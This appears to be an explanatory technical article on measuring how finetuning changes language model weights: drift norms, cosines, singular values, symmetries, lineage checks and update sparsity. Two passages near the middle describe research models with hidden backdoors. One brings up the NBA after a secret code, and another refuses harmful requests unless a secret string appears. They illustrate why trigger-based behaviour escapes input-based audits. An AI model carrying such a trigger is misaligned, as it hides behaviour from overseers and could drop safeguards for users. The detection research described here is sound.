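# Weight drift and gradient patterns as measures of how finetuning changes a language model

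## Weights, gradients and what finetuning does to them

Finetuning is further training of an already trained language model, usually on far less data than the first training used, to give it a new skill, manner or knowledge. It normally changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers the model uses to transform its inputs, but not its architecture. To study what finetuning did to a model, researchers can therefore compare its weights before and after. They can also examine the gradients, which the training procedure used to calculate each change to the weights.

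The base model is the model before the training under study, even if it has already been through several rounds of finetuning. The finetuned model is the model after that training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

### The matrices inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers that have the same design but different weights. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next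 token.

The attention block, one of two blocks in each layer, uses four matrices to move information between positions in the text. The query and key matrices produce two vectors for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, scaled and passed through a softmax, sets how much information moves from the second token to the first. The value matrix produces that information, and the output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the formula as softmax(QW^Q(KW^K)ᵀ/√d_k)VW^V, where Q, K and V are the incoming vectors, the three Ws are the query, key and value matrices, and d_k is the length of a key vector.

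The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In most recent models, a gate matrix and an up matrix each widen the vector, the block multiplies their outputs entry by entry, and a down matrix narrows the product again. The layer's remaining weights are normalisation weights, short vectors that rescale a block's inputs or outputs.

The seven matrices are named q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, o_proj, gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj in public code. OLMo-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers and 1.28 billion weights. Each of its attention matrices is 2,048 by 2,048, which is about 4.2 million entries.

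### Loss, gradient and one step

The loss is the number that training uses to measure how wrong the model is. For finetuning on example answers, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt, y_t is one token of the desired answer, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01.

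The gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. It has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. For example, a toy model with a single weight w might choose between two tokens, giving the first probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0, the probability is 0.5. If the first token is the right answer, the loss is −ln p = 0.693 and its derivative is −(1 − p) = −0.5, so a larger w would lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Here it multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is +0.05, which moves w to 0.05, raises p to 0.5125 and lowers the loss to 0.668. A second step on the same example starts from a gradient slightly smaller in magnitude, −0.4875, and moves w to 0.0988.

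A real run updates every trainable weight at once this way, using the gradient averaged over a batch of examples, and repeats the update hundreds or many thousands of times. Most runs use Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient based on that gradient's recent history, so the update is not simply proportional to the current gradient.

### Four terms for how developers finetune

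Supervised finetuning (SFT) uses the loss just given to train the model to reproduce example answers. Someone has to write or generate those answers first, and every token in them counts equally in the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Its loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how GPT-4o scored candidate answers for OLMo 2's DPO data, which came from 20 outside models and from OLMo's own SFT checkpoints. The best-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the developers drew the rejected one from the rest.

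In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a scorer rates them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored well. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or a fixed rule that checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers call the fixed-rule version RL with verifiable rewards.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the weight change. It does not define a loss, so it can be used with any of these three. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, ΔW = BA, usually times a constant. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) uses a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows. Each attention matrix of OLMo-1B then has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million, and the whole model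 has 2.1 million, equal to 0.16% of its weight count. The product BA can still change every entry of each matrix it is added to.

Developers often apply these methods in sequence. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained a pretrained model with SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, and reported gains at each stage. They also ran RL directly on the pretrained model. When a model is trained in stages, its weight difference depends on which two checkpoints are compared. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the final weights gives the combined change from all three stages, while subtracting the DPO checkpoint's weights isolates the change from RL.

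### Singular values on a small matrix

A weight difference for one attention matrix of OLMo-1B is a table of 4.2 million numbers, with few patterns directly visible. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by strength. A small example is the 2×2 difference ΔW with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2).

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2) maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, −3), which is three times as long and points in a different direction. A second input, (1, −1), is at right angles to the first, and the matrix maps it to (1, 1) without changing its length. The stretch factors, 3 and 1, are the singular values. The input directions are the right singular vectors and the output directions are the left singular vectors, all scaled to length 1. The matrix stretches every other input direction by a factor between 1 and 3.

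The matrix is the sum of the two corresponding pieces. The strong piece has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and the weak one has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Each piece has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The squares of the singular values, 9 and 1, add up to 10, which is also the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, so the strong piece accounts for nine tenths of that sum. LoRA with one column in B and one row in A could produce either piece but not their sum.

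For a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix W, the change in output is W_after·a − W_before·a = ΔW·a. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from this identity and applies SVD to the differences in the attention output and down matrices, because those two add their output directly to the residual stream. The left singular vectors with the largest singular values are the directions in which finetuning can change the stream most.

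ΔW shows how finetuning can change a layer's output, but the actual change also depends on the layer's inputs. If every vector that reaches the 2×2 layer in practice points along (1, −1), the direction with stretch 3 has no effect, and a researcher who looks only at ΔW will misjudge what changed.

### Weights, representations, behaviour

Finetuning can change a model at three levels: weights, representations and behaviour. The change in weights is ΔW. Representations are the internal activations a model computes from an input, and behaviour is its output probabilities and the text generated from them. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares behaviour. It subtracts the base model's logits from the finetuned model's, token by token, and ranks tokens by the difference over a collection of texts.

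If two models behave differently on the same input under the same conditions, their weights must differ. However, the size of the difference in weights does not determine the size of the difference in behaviour, or vice versa.

Large weight changes can leave a model's behaviour exactly the same. In the attention formula above, doubling every entry of the query matrix and halving every entry of the key matrix changes neither their products nor any output. Zhao and colleagues collect many such symmetries. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes how reordering the neurons of a feed-forward block, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, preserves the function the block computes. *ARO* (2026) describes a still broader case, in which one rotation, applied consistently to all the matrices that touch the residual stream, preserves the transformer's function.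 This also rotates the activations in the stream, so a naive comparison would find large changes in the weights and activations but none in the outputs. Finetuning is unlikely to carry out such a rearrangement in full, since it moves in small steps from the base model's arrangement. The symmetries still rule out any fixed conversion from weight distance to behavioural distance.

Changing a single weight can also severely damage a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, at row 3968 and column 7003 of an early layer's down matrix. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. When they instead removed the 7,000 other largest weights in the model, accuracy was still 69.22%.

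Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the collapse in five models at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they zeroed two of the largest down-matrix weights and found no effect. They took this as a sign that the phenomenon is not universal, but the evidence is weak because they may have removed the wrong weights. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by the activation spikes they cause, and stress that a super weight need not be the largest weight.

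Their training experiment is more relevant to finetuning. They trained only 4,096 supposed super weights in OLMo-1B and froze everything else. Accuracy on a four-choice science test dropped from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.18%. The random-position result comes from one run on one small model, so the exact gap is not very reliable, but both experiments trained the same number of weights, so counting trained weights could not have distinguished the two outcomes.

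In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that two networks can also give similar outputs from dissimilar activations. If the outputs differ, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference. They also warn that high similarity on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy.

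That warning applies especially to models that Goel and colleagues built. One of them, a finetuned version of Qwen3-8B, brings up the NBA if the prompt opens with "Your SEP code is 432…" and answers normally otherwise. Another language model tried to guess the hidden topic of each model in a test set, where every model had its own topic and code, from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. Its guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale.

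### Why researchers measure weights

The main advantage of comparing weights is that it needs no test inputs. Questioning a model or examining its activations can only detect what the chosen inputs set off, so both can miss behavior that depends on a hidden trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan demonstrate this problem for activations with a model that refuses harmful requests unless a secret string is present. A standard method for finding the main directions of variation in activations separated prompts with the string from prompts without it when the sample included 313 prompts with the string, but failed when it included 10. An outsider who does not know the string would have no such prompts to include.

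The other, practical reason is that developers often publish weights without the training data, and Goel and colleagues note that even a published dataset may be too large to work through. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 finetuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by July 2025. Anyone can download such a model and its base and subtract one set of weights from the other, and some researchers try to infer from the difference what the model learned in finetuning. The subtraction requires a public base, and Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has none. They released their own model, Olmo 3, with checkpoints, data and code for every stage, so researchers can check a conclusion drawn from its weights against the data that caused the change.

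Subtracting one checkpoint from the other gives the net difference in weights. The first family of measures describes how large this difference is, how many weights it touches, how many directions it uses and which layers it is in. Two checkpoints are enough to compute all of these. But the net difference is the sum of all the updates, and updates can cancel. If the toy model is trained on a third example, in which the second token is correct, the gradient is +0.525 and w falls from 0.0988 to 0.0463, so the net change after three updates of about 0.05 each is smaller than any one of them.

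The second family measures the size, rank and direction of the gradients in each layer, at one checkpoint or over a whole run. Gradients show pressure on the weights even when later steps undo its effect, but computing them requires a loss and a set of examples. Someone who has the two checkpoints but not the training data therefore cannot recompute the gradients of the original run. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) studies this case, with both checkpoints and the optimizer known, and looks for substitute data that would finetune the base model as effectively as the original data. Gradients on the substitute data can be informative, but they come from different text than the original run used.

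## Measuring the distance between two checkpoints

Weight drift is the size of the weight difference ΔW (the weight diff) in one matrix or in the whole model. Two diffs can be equally large under one distance measure and differ a lot in size under another, so a drift figure is only useful if the reader knows which measure was used.

The usual distance is the Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F = √(Σ ΔW_ij²), where ΔW is the difference between the two checkpoints' weights. It is the straight-line (L2) distance between the two models when each weight is treated as one coordinate. Squaring makes one large change count for more than many small ones with the same total.

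A weight change with a Frobenius norm of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the original weights were. Relative drift, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F, therefore divides the norm of the change by the norm of the base matrix W. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for image models under the name relative weight change.

The L1 norm, Σ|ΔW_ij|, adds up the absolute changes. At a fixed Frobenius norm, it rises as the change spreads over more entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value of ΔW. It measures the largest shift ΔW can cause in a layer's output for an input of length 1, and it does not depend on the smaller singular values.

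Mean relative change per weight is the average of each weight's absolute change divided by its absolute starting value, (1/N) Σ |ΔW_ij| / |W_ij|. *TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for choosing which attention matrices to freeze. The measure is very sensitive to weights that start near zero. If two weights start at 1 and 0.001 and both move by 0.01, they change by 1% and 1,000%. The mean is about 500%, while the relative drift of the pair is 1.4%.

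The cosine between two weight sets is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms: ⟨W, W′⟩ / (‖W‖_F ‖W′‖_F). It is 1 if the two sets point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Finetuning barely changes it. If ΔW is at right angles to W, a relative drift of 1% gives a cosine of 0.99995, and a drift of 10% gives 0.995. A small drift always gives a high cosine, but a large drift can too. For example, doubling every weight is a drift of 100% and leaves the cosine at 1.

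The same formula applied to two weight diffs shows whether two training runs moved the weights in the same direction, provided both diffs start from comparable bases.

### Two changes of equal norm

For example, a base matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has a Frobenius norm of √10, about 3.16. One finetuning run might change a single entry, producing a diff with rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0). Another might change all four entries, producing a diff with rows (0.15, 0.15) and (0.15, −0.15).

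| Measure | Single-entry diff | Four-entry diff |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Relative drift | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| L1 norm | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Spectral norm | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Cosine, base to finetuned | 0.9996 | 0.9962 |

The L1 norm doubles because the change is spread evenly across the diff's four entries. For a matrix with N entries, the L1 norm is between 1 and √N times the Frobenius norm. The upper limit is 2 times for this diff and 2,048 times for a 2,048 by 2,048 attention matrix.

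The spectral norms differ because the single-entry diff acts on only one input coordinate. It shifts the output for (1, 0) by 0.3 and does not change the output for (0, 1), while the four-entry diff shifts the output for every input of length 1 by 0.21. The root-mean-square shift over all input directions is 0.21 for both, since it depends only on the Frobenius norm and the width of the matrix.

The cosines differ because the single-entry diff mostly lengthens the base matrix along its existing direction, while most of the four-entry diff is at right angles to that direction. The cosine between the two diffs is 0.5. Mean relative change per weight is undefined here because two of the base weights are zero.

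### From one matrix to a whole model

A language model has hundreds of matrices, and a researcher can report drift for each matrix, for each layer or for the whole model. Whole-model drift can be calculated by pooling, which treats all the weights as one long list, or by averaging the relative drifts of the separate matrices. These two methods can give very different results. If a matrix of norm 100 moves by 1 and a matrix of norm 10 moves by 2, their relative drifts are 1% and 20%. The average is 10.5%, but the pooled drift is √5/√10,100, or 2.2%.

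A distance computed over all of a model's weights at once mostly reflects changes in the largest matrices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, lists the matrix shapes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each layer of that model, the three feed-forward matrices hold 88% of the weights in the layer's seven matrices, and the key matrix holds less than 1%. If every weight moved by a similar amount, tripling the change in the key matrices would hardly affect the total distance.

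Averaging over tensors has the opposite bias. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026), also a single-author preprint, averages over all the weight tensors in a layer, so a normalisation vector with a few thousand entries counts as much as a matrix with tens of millions. Including normalisation vectors can raise the average, because their weights are mostly positive and two lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine even if they are unrelated.

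A small part of a model can also dominate the pooled distance if it moves much further than the rest. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) finetuned a 421-million-weight model that picks answers to multiple-choice questions rather than generating text. They trained its output parts at four times the learning rate of the rest. Those parts contain 6.3% of the weights but account for about half of the squared distance between a plain finetune and a specialised one. Copying only those parts from the specialised model into the plain one transferred none of the specialised skills.

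### Published magnitudes

Wang measured the relative drift between the base and instruct releases of eight models. An instruct release is a version the developer has finetuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Mean relative drift |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% |
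| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% |

The order of magnitude is probably right, since Altaf found 1% to 13% for seven base and instruct pairs from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The exact values are less reliable, because another table in Wang's preprint gives 1.6% for Mistral, 0.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and 12.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, which reverses the order of the two smallest values.

Altaf could split the drift in OLMo 2 1B by training method because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. SFT moved the weights by 9.8% of their size, while DPO and RL each moved them by less than half a percent. The drift from base to final model was almost the same as the drift from SFT alone. If a step of 0.5% is at right angles to a step of 9.8%, the combined distance is only 9.81%. A drift figure for the whole pipeline would therefore be almost the same if the developers had skipped DPO and RL.

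The imbalance also appears in models other than OLMo. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared SFT with the RL that followed it in open models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The RL step was between 0.004 and 0.17 times as large as the total change. This casts doubt on Wang's suggestion that the large drift of the Llama 3.2 models is linked to heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback, because SFT accounts for nearly all of the distance in the pipelines where researchers could separate the stages. Wang does warn that architecture, data and training method all differ between the families.

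Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a base model further on a very large specialised corpus, moves the weights much more. Altaf measured three Qwen2.5 models specialised for code or mathematics and found diffs about as large as the weights, with cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 to their bases. Wang reports cosines of 0.52 to 0.75 for a similar set, but some of the accompanying drifts look too small. Two matrices with a cosine of 0.70 differ by at least 71% of the base's norm, yet Wang lists a drift of 36% for a model with a mean cosine of 0.70. The mismatch could come from averaging over very uneven tensors, or from mixing two versions of the ratio, since Wang uses a symmetric version in some experiments.

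The range is even wider outside language models. Turkoglu and colleagues finetuned models pretrained on satellite images and found relative drifts from about 14% to more than 100%, depending on the model and the task. A 10% drift is large for an instruct release but small for these satellite-image models, so there is no general threshold for a "large" change.

### Learning rate, steps and weight decay

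Drift depends heavily on optimizer settings. Adam rescales the gradients, so the learning rate largely sets the length of a step, whether the gradient is large or small. More or longer steps normally move the weights further, even if the model learns nothing useful.

Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data with the same optimizer. The DPO runs started from the SFT model and used a quarter of the other runs' learning rate.

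| Training data | Steps | ‖ΔW‖_F |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 680 | 6.3 |
| Python code, longer run | 1,820 | 10.1 |
| Instructions (SFT) | 1,840 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 12.1 |
| Wikipedia, words shuffled | 1,920 | 12.3 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 570 | 1.37 |
| Preference pairs, half swapped (DPO) | 570 | 1.37 |

The code runs' drift differs from that of SFT by a factor of 1.65 at 680 steps and by 3% at 1,820. The longer code run also used about 2.7 times as much text, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the number of steps. With 2.7 times the steps, the longer run drifted 1.6 times as far. This is close to the square root of 2.7, which is roughly how distance grows when successive steps point in mostly unrelated directions.

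The same rule accounts for most of the gap between SFT and DPO. The DPO run used a quarter of the SFT run's learning rate and took 570 steps instead of 1,840. Multiplying the SFT run's drift of 10.4 by a quarter and by the square root of 570/1,840 predicts a drift of 1.45, and the measured value is 1.37. This calculation is rough, and the data also has some effect. Training on Wikipedia moved the weights 16% further than training on the instructions did, in almost the same number of steps. Still, the rule means that the small drift of a DPO stage is weak evidence that the model learned little from it.

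The control runs show more directly that equal drift can go with very different amounts of learning. A model can learn little beyond word frequencies from shuffled Wikipedia text, yet training on it moved the weights slightly further than training on normal Wikipedia text. In the swapped DPO run, Altaf exchanged the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which removes any consistent preference. On about 190 held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the chosen answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance. Their drifts were equal to three digits. This evidence comes from one small model with modest preference learning.

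Weight decay, a common optimizer setting, adds drift unrelated to the data. At each step it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay constant. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay constant of 0.1, 10,000 steps shrink all the weights by 2% even if every gradient is zero. That is more than the total drift Wang reports for Qwen2.5-7B. Because this shrinkage is uniform, the cosine to the base stays at exactly 1, so comparing cosine and drift can reveal pure shrinkage. Altaf used no weight decay, so his figures do not include this effect.

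### The distance between two runs

A natural yardstick for drift is the distance between two runs that differ only in their random seed, which affects, for instance, the order of the examples. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the plain finetune moved the weights by 0.44% of their norm, and two plain finetunes with different seeds were 0.47% apart. The specialised models were 0.46% to 0.52% from the plain one, so distance alone could hardly distinguish a model with a new skill from a plain finetune with a different seed.

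The cosine between diffs relates these numbers. Khan and colleagues found a cosine of 0.42 between the diffs of two seeds of one recipe, both measured from the released weights. Two diffs of length 0.44 with that cosine end 0.47 apart. Models trained with different recipes had almost the same average cosine, 0.41, so most of the shared direction came from finetuning on this kind of data, rather than from the particular recipe.

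A shared reference can also create a high cosine by itself. Suppose that three runs, a, b and r, differ from a common centre by independent noise of equal length. The diffs a − r and b − r both contain −r. Their dot product is ‖r‖² and each has length √2‖r‖, so their cosine is 0.5 even though a and b share nothing. Khan and colleagues found almost exactly this value, a cosine of 0.50, for two plain seeds measured from a third. Different specialised models, measured from that same third seed, averaged 0.45. Without the plain-seed control, 0.45 might have looked like evidence of a shared skill.

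They then measured each specialised model against a different plain seed, so that the diffs no longer shared a reference. For the recipe that taught the model to handle renamed options, the cosine between the diffs from two seeds fell to 0.04, compared with 0.02 for unrelated pairs. They estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of a specialised diff comes from the recipe and that the rest is seed noise.

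Near-zero cosines also need a baseline. Two random diffs for a matrix with 4.2 million entries have a typical cosine of about 0.0005, so a cosine of −0.01 can be well outside the range expected by chance even though the diffs barely overlap. Qi and colleagues compared SFT diffs with the RL diffs that followed them, using the part of each diff that recombines the base matrix's singular directions. Of 12 pairs, six had cosines significantly below chance, three were slightly above it and three were indistinguishable from it. Qi and colleagues interpret the negative values as RL partially reversing SFT. However, the values are small, and the baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely. The 0.41 average in Khan and colleagues' experiments shows that this assumption need not hold for two finetunes of one model.

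### Symmetries and shared coordinates

All these distances compare each weight in one checkpoint with the weight at the same position in the other. That only makes sense if the position has the same role in both models. If it doesn't, the distance can be badly misleading, as the symmetries described earlier show.

The base matrix in the earlier example has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). If its two outputs feed another layer, we can swap its rows to get (0, 1) and (3, 0), and swap that layer's columns to match, without changing the function the network computes. But the cosine between the original and row-swapped matrices is 0, and the relative drift is √2, or 141%.

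Wang ran this test on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B by randomly reordering the 8,960 hidden units of its feed-forward block. The outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, but the block's mean cosine similarity to the instruct model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Reordering the attention heads, which are parallel units within each attention block, also leaves the way a model works unchanged. In the three models Wang tested, it lowered the cosine similarity from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

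Cosine is more robust than relative drift to moderate rescaling, though rescaling can distort both. A developer can multiply a normalisation weight by some factor and divide the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factor without changing any output. With random factors between 0.5 and 2, Wang found that the cosine for the attention block stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, while the relative drift rose by a factor of 7 to 23.

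Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, reject weight distance for this reason. They work on removing the influence of deleted data from small image models, and they compare outputs instead, for example by KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. They slightly overstate the problem when they write that reordering hidden units can create an arbitrarily large distance. Reordering leaves the norm of the weights unchanged, so the distance can be at most twice that norm, whereas rescaling can make it arbitrarily large.

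LoRA has its own symmetry, in that different pairs of B and A can have the same product, since (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix R. The single-entry diff above, for instance, is the product of the column (1, 0) and the row (0.3, 0), and also of the column (10, 0) and the row (0.03, 0). The B matrices of two LoRA runs can therefore differ tenfold even when the models are identical. Multiplying out ΔW, including the scaling constant, before measuring distance avoids this problem.

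*Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* treats all weight sets that define the same function as a single point. This is usually unnecessary for ordinary finetuning, which keeps the base model's arrangement of units, as the cosines above 0.99 between Wang's base and instruct models confirm. Distances between checkpoints that share this arrangement are meaningful, but distances between models trained separately from different random starting points mostly reflect the arbitrary arrangement of their units.

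### Checking that one checkpoint descends from another

Before measuring drift, a researcher has to know that the finetuned checkpoint was trained from the supposed base. Public records are unreliable for checking this. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming a base model is optional, unverified and often empty.

Checking the cosine between the two weight sets takes little compute. For unrelated models of the same shape, the cosine between large matrices is close to 0, while Altaf found at least 0.99 for all seven base and instruct pairs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested several methods on small general-purpose networks and GPT-2-style language models of about 30 million weights, all with known ancestry. Cosine and an aligned version of the Frobenius distance separated descendants from other models perfectly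 in both groups, but comparing singular values alone did so only for the general-purpose networks. The result is encouraging, but the models were very small, and nobody had tried to disguise them by reordering their units.

Altaf used this check to compare the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the main version of the released base model, the obvious choice of parent. The cosine was 0.00 over all 112 matrices, and Altaf concluded that the two did not share an initialisation. The likely parent, with a cosine of 0.995 to the SFT model, was a checkpoint from the end of the developers' third run of mid-training (a late stage of pretraining). They had published it only as a side branch. Altaf had not confirmed with the developers why the main version did not match.

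The false diff looked normal by stable rank, another common measure, which is low when a few directions dominate a matrix. Its stable rank was 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the diff from the likely parent and 0.336 for random matrices of the same shapes. Stable rank does not depend on a matrix's overall size, so it could not reveal the mistake. Relative drift probably would have, because it is about 141% between two unrelated sets of weights with similar norms.

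A high cosine does not identify which of several closely related checkpoints is the parent. The checkpoints from the first two mid-training runs, which the developers describe as exploratory, had a cosine of 0.991 to the SFT model. For weight sets of equal norm, that corresponds to a drift of about 13%, compared with 10% for a cosine of 0.995. Using one of these checkpoints as the parent would therefore have overstated the effect of SFT by about a third.

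A low cosine is ambiguous too. Wang measured a mean cosine of only 0.64 between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although the Coder model's developers report that they started from Qwen2.5-7B. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can also reorder its hidden units, which brings the cosine close to 0 without changing the model's outputs.

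## Counting which weights changed, and the effect of numerical precision

Update sparsity is the share of weights that have the same value in both checkpoints, whereas drift measures how far the weights moved. In the 2×2 example above, the two diffs have equal Frobenius norms, but the single-entry diff has a sparsity of 75% and the four-entry diff has a sparsity of 0%. "Sparse" describes only the diff here. A finetuned model with a sparse diff normally has no more zero weights than its base.

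*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, while SFT changes nearly all of them. Other researchers have since found the same contrast, but the percentages depend heavily on the number format used to store the weights.

### How bf16 rounds a small change away

Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. Between each power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values. For example, 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.015625) and 2⁻⁵ (0.03125), so neighbouring values there are 0.015625/128, or about 0.00012, apart. The spacing doubles at every power of two and is between 0.39% and 0.78% of the number.

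If the optimizer adds 0.000001 to a bf16 weight near 0.02, the result rounds back to the old value, which is still the nearest one bf16 can represent. A thousand such steps, each rounded separately, would leave the weight unchanged.

Many training programs avoid this loss by keeping a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format whose neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart. The optimizer updates this master copy, and the program rounds it to bf16 each time it runs the model. After about 61 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, the master copy passes the midpoint between two bf16 values and the bf16 weight jumps by 0.00012. A released bf16 checkpoint doesn't include the master copy, so a weight that appears unchanged may have moved by an amount too small to change its rounded value.

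Altaf ran into this problem in his first round of finetuning runs, where he kept the weights only in bf16 and 77% to 98% of them never changed. He discarded those runs because the measured diff was an artefact of rounding. When he kept the weights in float32, at most 0.001% were unchanged after any run, including his DPO runs.

### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. For a weight near 0.02, the test misses no changes, because neighbouring bf16 values are at least 0.00012 apart. Below about 0.002, however, neighbouring values are closer together than the tolerance, so the test can miss real changes. For example, a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged.

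In the paper's appendix, raising the tolerance from 0.00000001 to 0.00001 increases the measured sparsity of one RL-trained mathematics model from 52% to 81%. The same change barely affects another, DeepSeek Math 7B, whose sparsity rises from 68.1% to 68.5%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, 0.1% of the larger value. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so this test counts a weight as unchanged only if its value is identical. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed tolerance on two RL models that Zhu and colleagues had also measured. They found 77% of DeepScaleR's weights and 70% of DeepCoder's unchanged, compared with 54% and 46% under the relative test.

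Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a fixed tolerance counts two large weights as different even though bf16 would round them to the same value. This can't happen if both checkpoints are already in bf16, so for most released models a fixed tolerance can only overstate sparsity.

### Sparse changes under RL, dense changes under SFT

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after a training stage. They use "RL" broadly, to include DPO and similar preference methods. The table gives some of their results. GRPO, PRIME and PPO are RL algorithms that differ in how they convert scores into weight changes.

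| Finetuned model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | RL (GRPO) | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | RL (PRIME) | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | RL (PPO) | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL (GRPO) | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |

In the main comparison of ten model pairs, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, though an appendix lists one more preference-trained model at 53%. The SFT stages of three models left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

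Nearly all matrices had a similar share of changed weights, and in four models the diffs averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse diff can have full rank. For example, if training changed every diagonal entry of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and nothing else, it would alter only one entry in 2,048, but the diff would have full rank. LoRA diffs can be dense but low in rank.

Normalisation weights were an exception and hardly ever changed, plausibly because of rounding. These weights are often much larger than matrix entries, and the gaps between bf16 values grow with magnitude. Near 1, the gaps are 0.004 to 0.008, so much smaller updates are rounded away.

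Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the weights that change is enough to match full training. After a full training run they recorded which weights had changed, went back to the starting model, and repeated the run with all the other weights frozen. They used DPO on an 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model and PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones. For DPO, the average over five reasoning tests was 41.9% against 40.3%, and for PRIME, the score on a mathematics test was 72.2% against 69.8%.

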